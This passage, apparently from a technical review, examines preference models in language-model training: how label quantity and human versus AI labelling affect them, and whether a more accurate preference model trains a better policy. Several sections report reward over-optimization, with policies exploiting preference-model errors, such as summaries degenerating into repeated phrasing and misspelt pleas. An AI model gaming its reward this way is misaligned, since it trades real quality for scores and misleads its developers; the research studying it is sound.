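More examples then made almost no difference. The average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples to train the model that writes the criteria, and 86.0% with 12,000. That is a gain of about 0.1 points per doubling, a tenth of the usual gain from human comparisons. When the researchers also trained the judge, its scores improved up to 3,000 examples and then levelled off, with no further gain even at 20,000.

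The criteria came from a 235-billion-parameter model that had already learned a great deal about good answers from other data. The examples mostly taught a smaller model to write those criteria down. The plateau probably reflects how quickly the smaller model learned to do this, or how well the judge could apply the criteria, so it doesn't show that 1,000 comparisons contain everything a model needs to know about people's preferences.

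The check on the criteria also limits what the method can learn. If people chose a response for a reason that the AI models can't identify, the criteria will probably fail to reproduce the choice, and the researchers will drop the example. The training data is therefore most likely to lose unusual tastes. The three benchmarks would not reveal much of this loss, because they mostly test correctness, safety and choices labelled by AI. A fairer test would measure whether written criteria also make accuracy level off on ordinary users' choices.

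### Which pairs should go to people?

AI labels agree with human ones more often on objective questions than on subjective ones. AI models that relabelled Skywork's gold pairs without human guidance matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools did better, by 6 points on objective questions and 13 points on subjective ones.

Labelling errors are not independent. An AI judge that overrates long answers will make the same mistake on thousands of pairs, and a preference model will learn that mistake. If the errors were independent, the noise formula would make a human label worth about 1.5 AI labels on an objective question and 4 on a subjective one, so AI labels at a tenth of the price would be the better buy for both. The argument for human labels on subjective questions therefore depends more on how consistently AI models err in the same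 direction than on how often they err.

Showing the AI models similar human-labelled pairs raised their agreement to 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, above people's agreement without tools. These figures may be slightly too high, because the examples came from the same gold set as the test pairs, and a near-duplicate could have revealed the answer.

These results suggest using people mainly on subjective questions, but Skywork's annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on. The researchers had found many other pairs too ambiguous to label, such as two replies that asked for the same clarification in different words. Skipping those pairs saves time, but a developer who skips every difficult subjective pair will lose the labels that AI is least able to supply.

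Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tried to learn from data how best to divide labelling between humans and AI. They used MultiPref, which has both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs, to train a model that predicts how well a preference model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. They then picked the mixture with the highest predicted performance.

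Preference models trained on these mixtures did better than those trained on human or AI labels alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels could be especially useful for prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, possibly because AI models handle easy prompts well enough and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

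A developer can also split the work between a preference model and an AI judge after training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use an ordinary preference model for most responses and a more expensive AI judge only when the preference model is uncertain. They argue that strong judges handle unfamiliar requests better but cost too much to use every time. This makes sense when the preference model is uncertain because its training data contained nothing similar. When it is uncertain because people disagree, a confident verdict from an AI judge would only hide the disagreement, and asking several people would be more informative.

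## Does a more accurate preference model train a better assistant?

A more accurate preference model often trains a better assistant, but a lead of a few percentage points in accuracy is a poor predictor of which of two models will do so. Held-out accuracy measures a preference model on responses like the ones people labelled. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that nobody has compared, where the scores may be wrong. It also moves the policy toward responses that the preference model overrates, because they receive the same reward as responses for which that score is accurate.

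### Scores that rise while quality falls

OpenAI researchers collected comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained a preference model on them. They then trained several policies against that model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the preference model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

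A heavily trained policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts repeat much of the same wording, and most end with a misspelt plea for help. Another of the researchers' tests suggests where the plea came from. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people don't ask for advice, and a preference model of the same size scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. A mistake like this probably lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs only slightly, but a policy can exploit it in every summary it writes.

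Asking people to judge a policy at many stages of training is slow, so Bai and colleagues also looked for over-optimization without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second to check the scores. The two models gave similar average scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 reinforcement learning samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that half of the data. Larger preference models were more robust to this.

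This test can't detect errors that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If the crowdworkers behind both halves overlooked dead links, both preference models would reward dead links, and their scores would still agree. True quality may therefore have stopped tracking the score well before 150,000 samples.

### How far can training go?

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. The divergence starts at zero and grows as the policy becomes more likely to produce responses that were rare under the starting policy. The simplest case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a developer generates *n* responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.6 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

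Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure how true quality changes with this divergence. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit their results:

gain from best-of-*n* = *d*(α − β*d*)

gain from reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon the preference model's errors outweigh the improvement. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, the gain disappears entirely once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-*n*, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

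Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the preference model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Noise accounts for half the apparent improvement, but higher scores still mean better responses on average.

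Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised true quality and reduced over-optimization. They also found weak evidence that two preference models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever combination of data and network size produced that loss. This supports judging preference models by held-out tests, at least when the models are of the same kind and trained on the same kind of data.

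In these experiments, a common safeguard, penalizing drift from the starting policy, had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a preference model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy, as Bai and colleagues did, is a more promising remedy.

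### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of adding data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. For *M* comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of *K*, the largest improvement over the starting policy is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy chooses among responses without regard to quality. They then use two separate arguments to bound how much a trained policy can improve.

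Raising the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) from the original distribution. A policy limited to a divergence of *K* can therefore improve by at most σ√(2*K*), so doubling this limit takes four times the divergence.

The second concerns data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best response in the data that suits the prompt. The best of 10 random draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. This average grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

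Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of these limits. A developer with *M* comparisons can compare every pair among about √(2*M*) responses, rank them by their wins, and choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. By this theory, the permitted divergence *K* should grow with log *M*, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising *K* by only about 0.7.

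This model's weakness is that it treats every response as unrelated to the rest, whereas real preference models are useful because they apply what they learned from one response to others. The proof is therefore a reason to try this formula on real preference models, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula will fit them.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label pairs of responses to prompts from Arena. They trained preference models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each preference model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored its picks. The table shows how well four formulas fit the results for the smallest preference model. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

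| Improvement grows in a straight line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence against the bottom two formulas, but it barely distinguishes between the top two. With noisy labels, log *M* fits the smallest network slightly better. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favour √(log *M*) for the two larger networks, though the differences in fit are again small.

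Either formula implies slow progress. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by only about 40%, and the last doubling in that range adds 74% as much as the first. If log *M* is correct instead, every doubling adds the same amount, as in Bai and colleagues' formula for accuracy. The choice of formula matters little for planning. A thousandfold increase beyond 300,000 comparisons would add 85% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under the first formula, and 111% under the second.

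The main reason for caution is that a model supplied all the labels. When Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed 33.6% of them, much the same pattern held, but random reversals are less harmful than a labelling habit that many workers share. They also chose the value of *n* at which each preference model's picks had the highest gold score. A developer has no gold model with which to find that value, so would probably get less from the same data. Finally, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

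### More accurate judges, worse stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence against relying on accuracy. The paper studies generative preference models, which write a verdict instead of calculating a score, as judges of short stories. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled pairs of stories. The researchers used these labels to train two types of judge, one that gave only its verdict and one that reasoned in writing first.

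At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices on held-out stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. The researchers then used both types of judge to train policies. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and direct preference optimization made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate verdict-only judge produced the better policy according to the gold model.

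| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of the policy trained by the verdict-only judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
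| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

These figures compare each policy at its best point in training. The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the ratings, not variation between repeated training runs.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge rose from 79.2% to 82.3% accuracy in its last 50 steps of training, yet the earlier version trained a better policy. Larger differences in accuracy did matter. Training a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%, and the best policy it produced was better than any from the untrained judge. But that policy deteriorated, and by the end of the run it was slightly worse than the untrained judge's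 policy.

Raychev and colleagues caution that reasoning itself may not have caused the reversal, because the two types of judge also differed in training method. The gold model also gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges that people don't have. When the researchers had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained with the verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. People might well have preferred the other policy's stories.

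The finding is therefore better evidence for being cautious about accuracy than for avoiding judges that reason. Even if the gold model has unusual preferences, it supplied both the accuracy test and the final ratings, and their results still conflicted.

### How well does accuracy predict the result?

Wen and colleagues measured how a preference model's accuracy relates to the performance of the policy trained on it. They made ten preference models by randomly reversing different shares of the labels in one dataset, then treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect copies. They optimized a policy against each copy and calculated its improvement as a share of the improvement from optimizing directly against the gold model.

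The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it a little, but copies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results. Their preference models differed only in random label noise. Models trained under different labelling protocols would also differ systematically, so accuracy might predict their results less well.

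Calibration predicted the policy's results even less well. The correlation between a standard measure of calibration error and those results was 0.17 for best-of-*n* and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges that performed about equally well on three benchmarks, using each to train the same kind of policy with 8 billion parameters. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed. This is only one pair of judges, and the one that produced the better policy came from the same Qwen3 series as the policies, which may have helped.

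### When a perfect ranking teaches slowly

A preference model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Training makes a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average. If the preference model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy tends to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks those responses perfectly.

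*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in the preference model's scores for the policy's responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies that minimum by ten. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this, because a preference model can spread its scores widely over responses the policy never produces and still give similar scores to the ones it does produce.

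They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold model. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate one by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these models, with all their scores on a common scale.

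| Preference model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Variance of scores for the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the imperfect models raised true quality faster than the gold model's scores did. That advantage doesn't last, because true quality levels off sooner with an imperfect model and may then fall. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated with the variance of the scores at 0.83, and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94.

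Accuracy alone correlated negatively with improvement, but Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. They deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with little variance, which pulls the correlation down. They also tested four public preference models. Training with the highest-variance model increased the scores it assigned the most, but didn't produce the best policy because the model was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of preference models can be right for every developer.

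The third row of the table is a particular concern for anyone who buys or reuses old comparisons. The preference model in that row was 76% accurate on responses like its training data but only 59% accurate on the policy's responses. A developer who used only the usual held-out test would have ranked it above the model trained on the policy's own responses.

### Choosing a better test

The evidence is mixed on whether testing a preference model on the policy's own responses predicts results better than a standard benchmark does. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage, likely because their preference models had all learned from the same pairs and differed only in label noise, so a model that was accurate on one set of responses was probably accurate on others. Razin and colleagues varied which responses the models trained on, which is closer to a developer's choice of what to label.

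The quality of the test responses mattered more in Wen and colleagues' experiments. For best-of-*n*, the most informative comparisons were between a middling response and a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they were between a very good response and a middling one, probably because it pushes the policy further and so depends more on how the preference model ranks good responses. Changing the prompts also made accuracy a weaker predictor of the reinforcement learning results. A team should therefore test the preference model on the kinds of request it plans to use in training, and include some excellent responses.

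Another approach is to count some mistakes more heavily than others. Ordinary accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally bad, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some are harmless to a policy in training and a few help it. Its measures account for this and usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

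The right test also depends on how the developer will use the scores. For best-of-*n*, accuracy is reasonable to maximize, because a perfectly accurate preference model always picks the best response, however close together its scores are. Scores on *RewardBench 2* strongly predicted how well preference models did at best-of-*n*. For reinforcement learning, it mattered whether the preference model and the policy came from the same model family, and a benchmark score for the preference model alone can't reflect that.

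A team choosing between two labelling protocols can train a small policy on each set of labels and have people compare the results, instead of relying on any of these measures. Bai and colleagues did this when they tested whether newer responses made better training data. This test costs more than calculating accuracy, and a larger policy could change which protocol does better. The judges should be able to check facts, or they may reward the same mistakes as the labellers.
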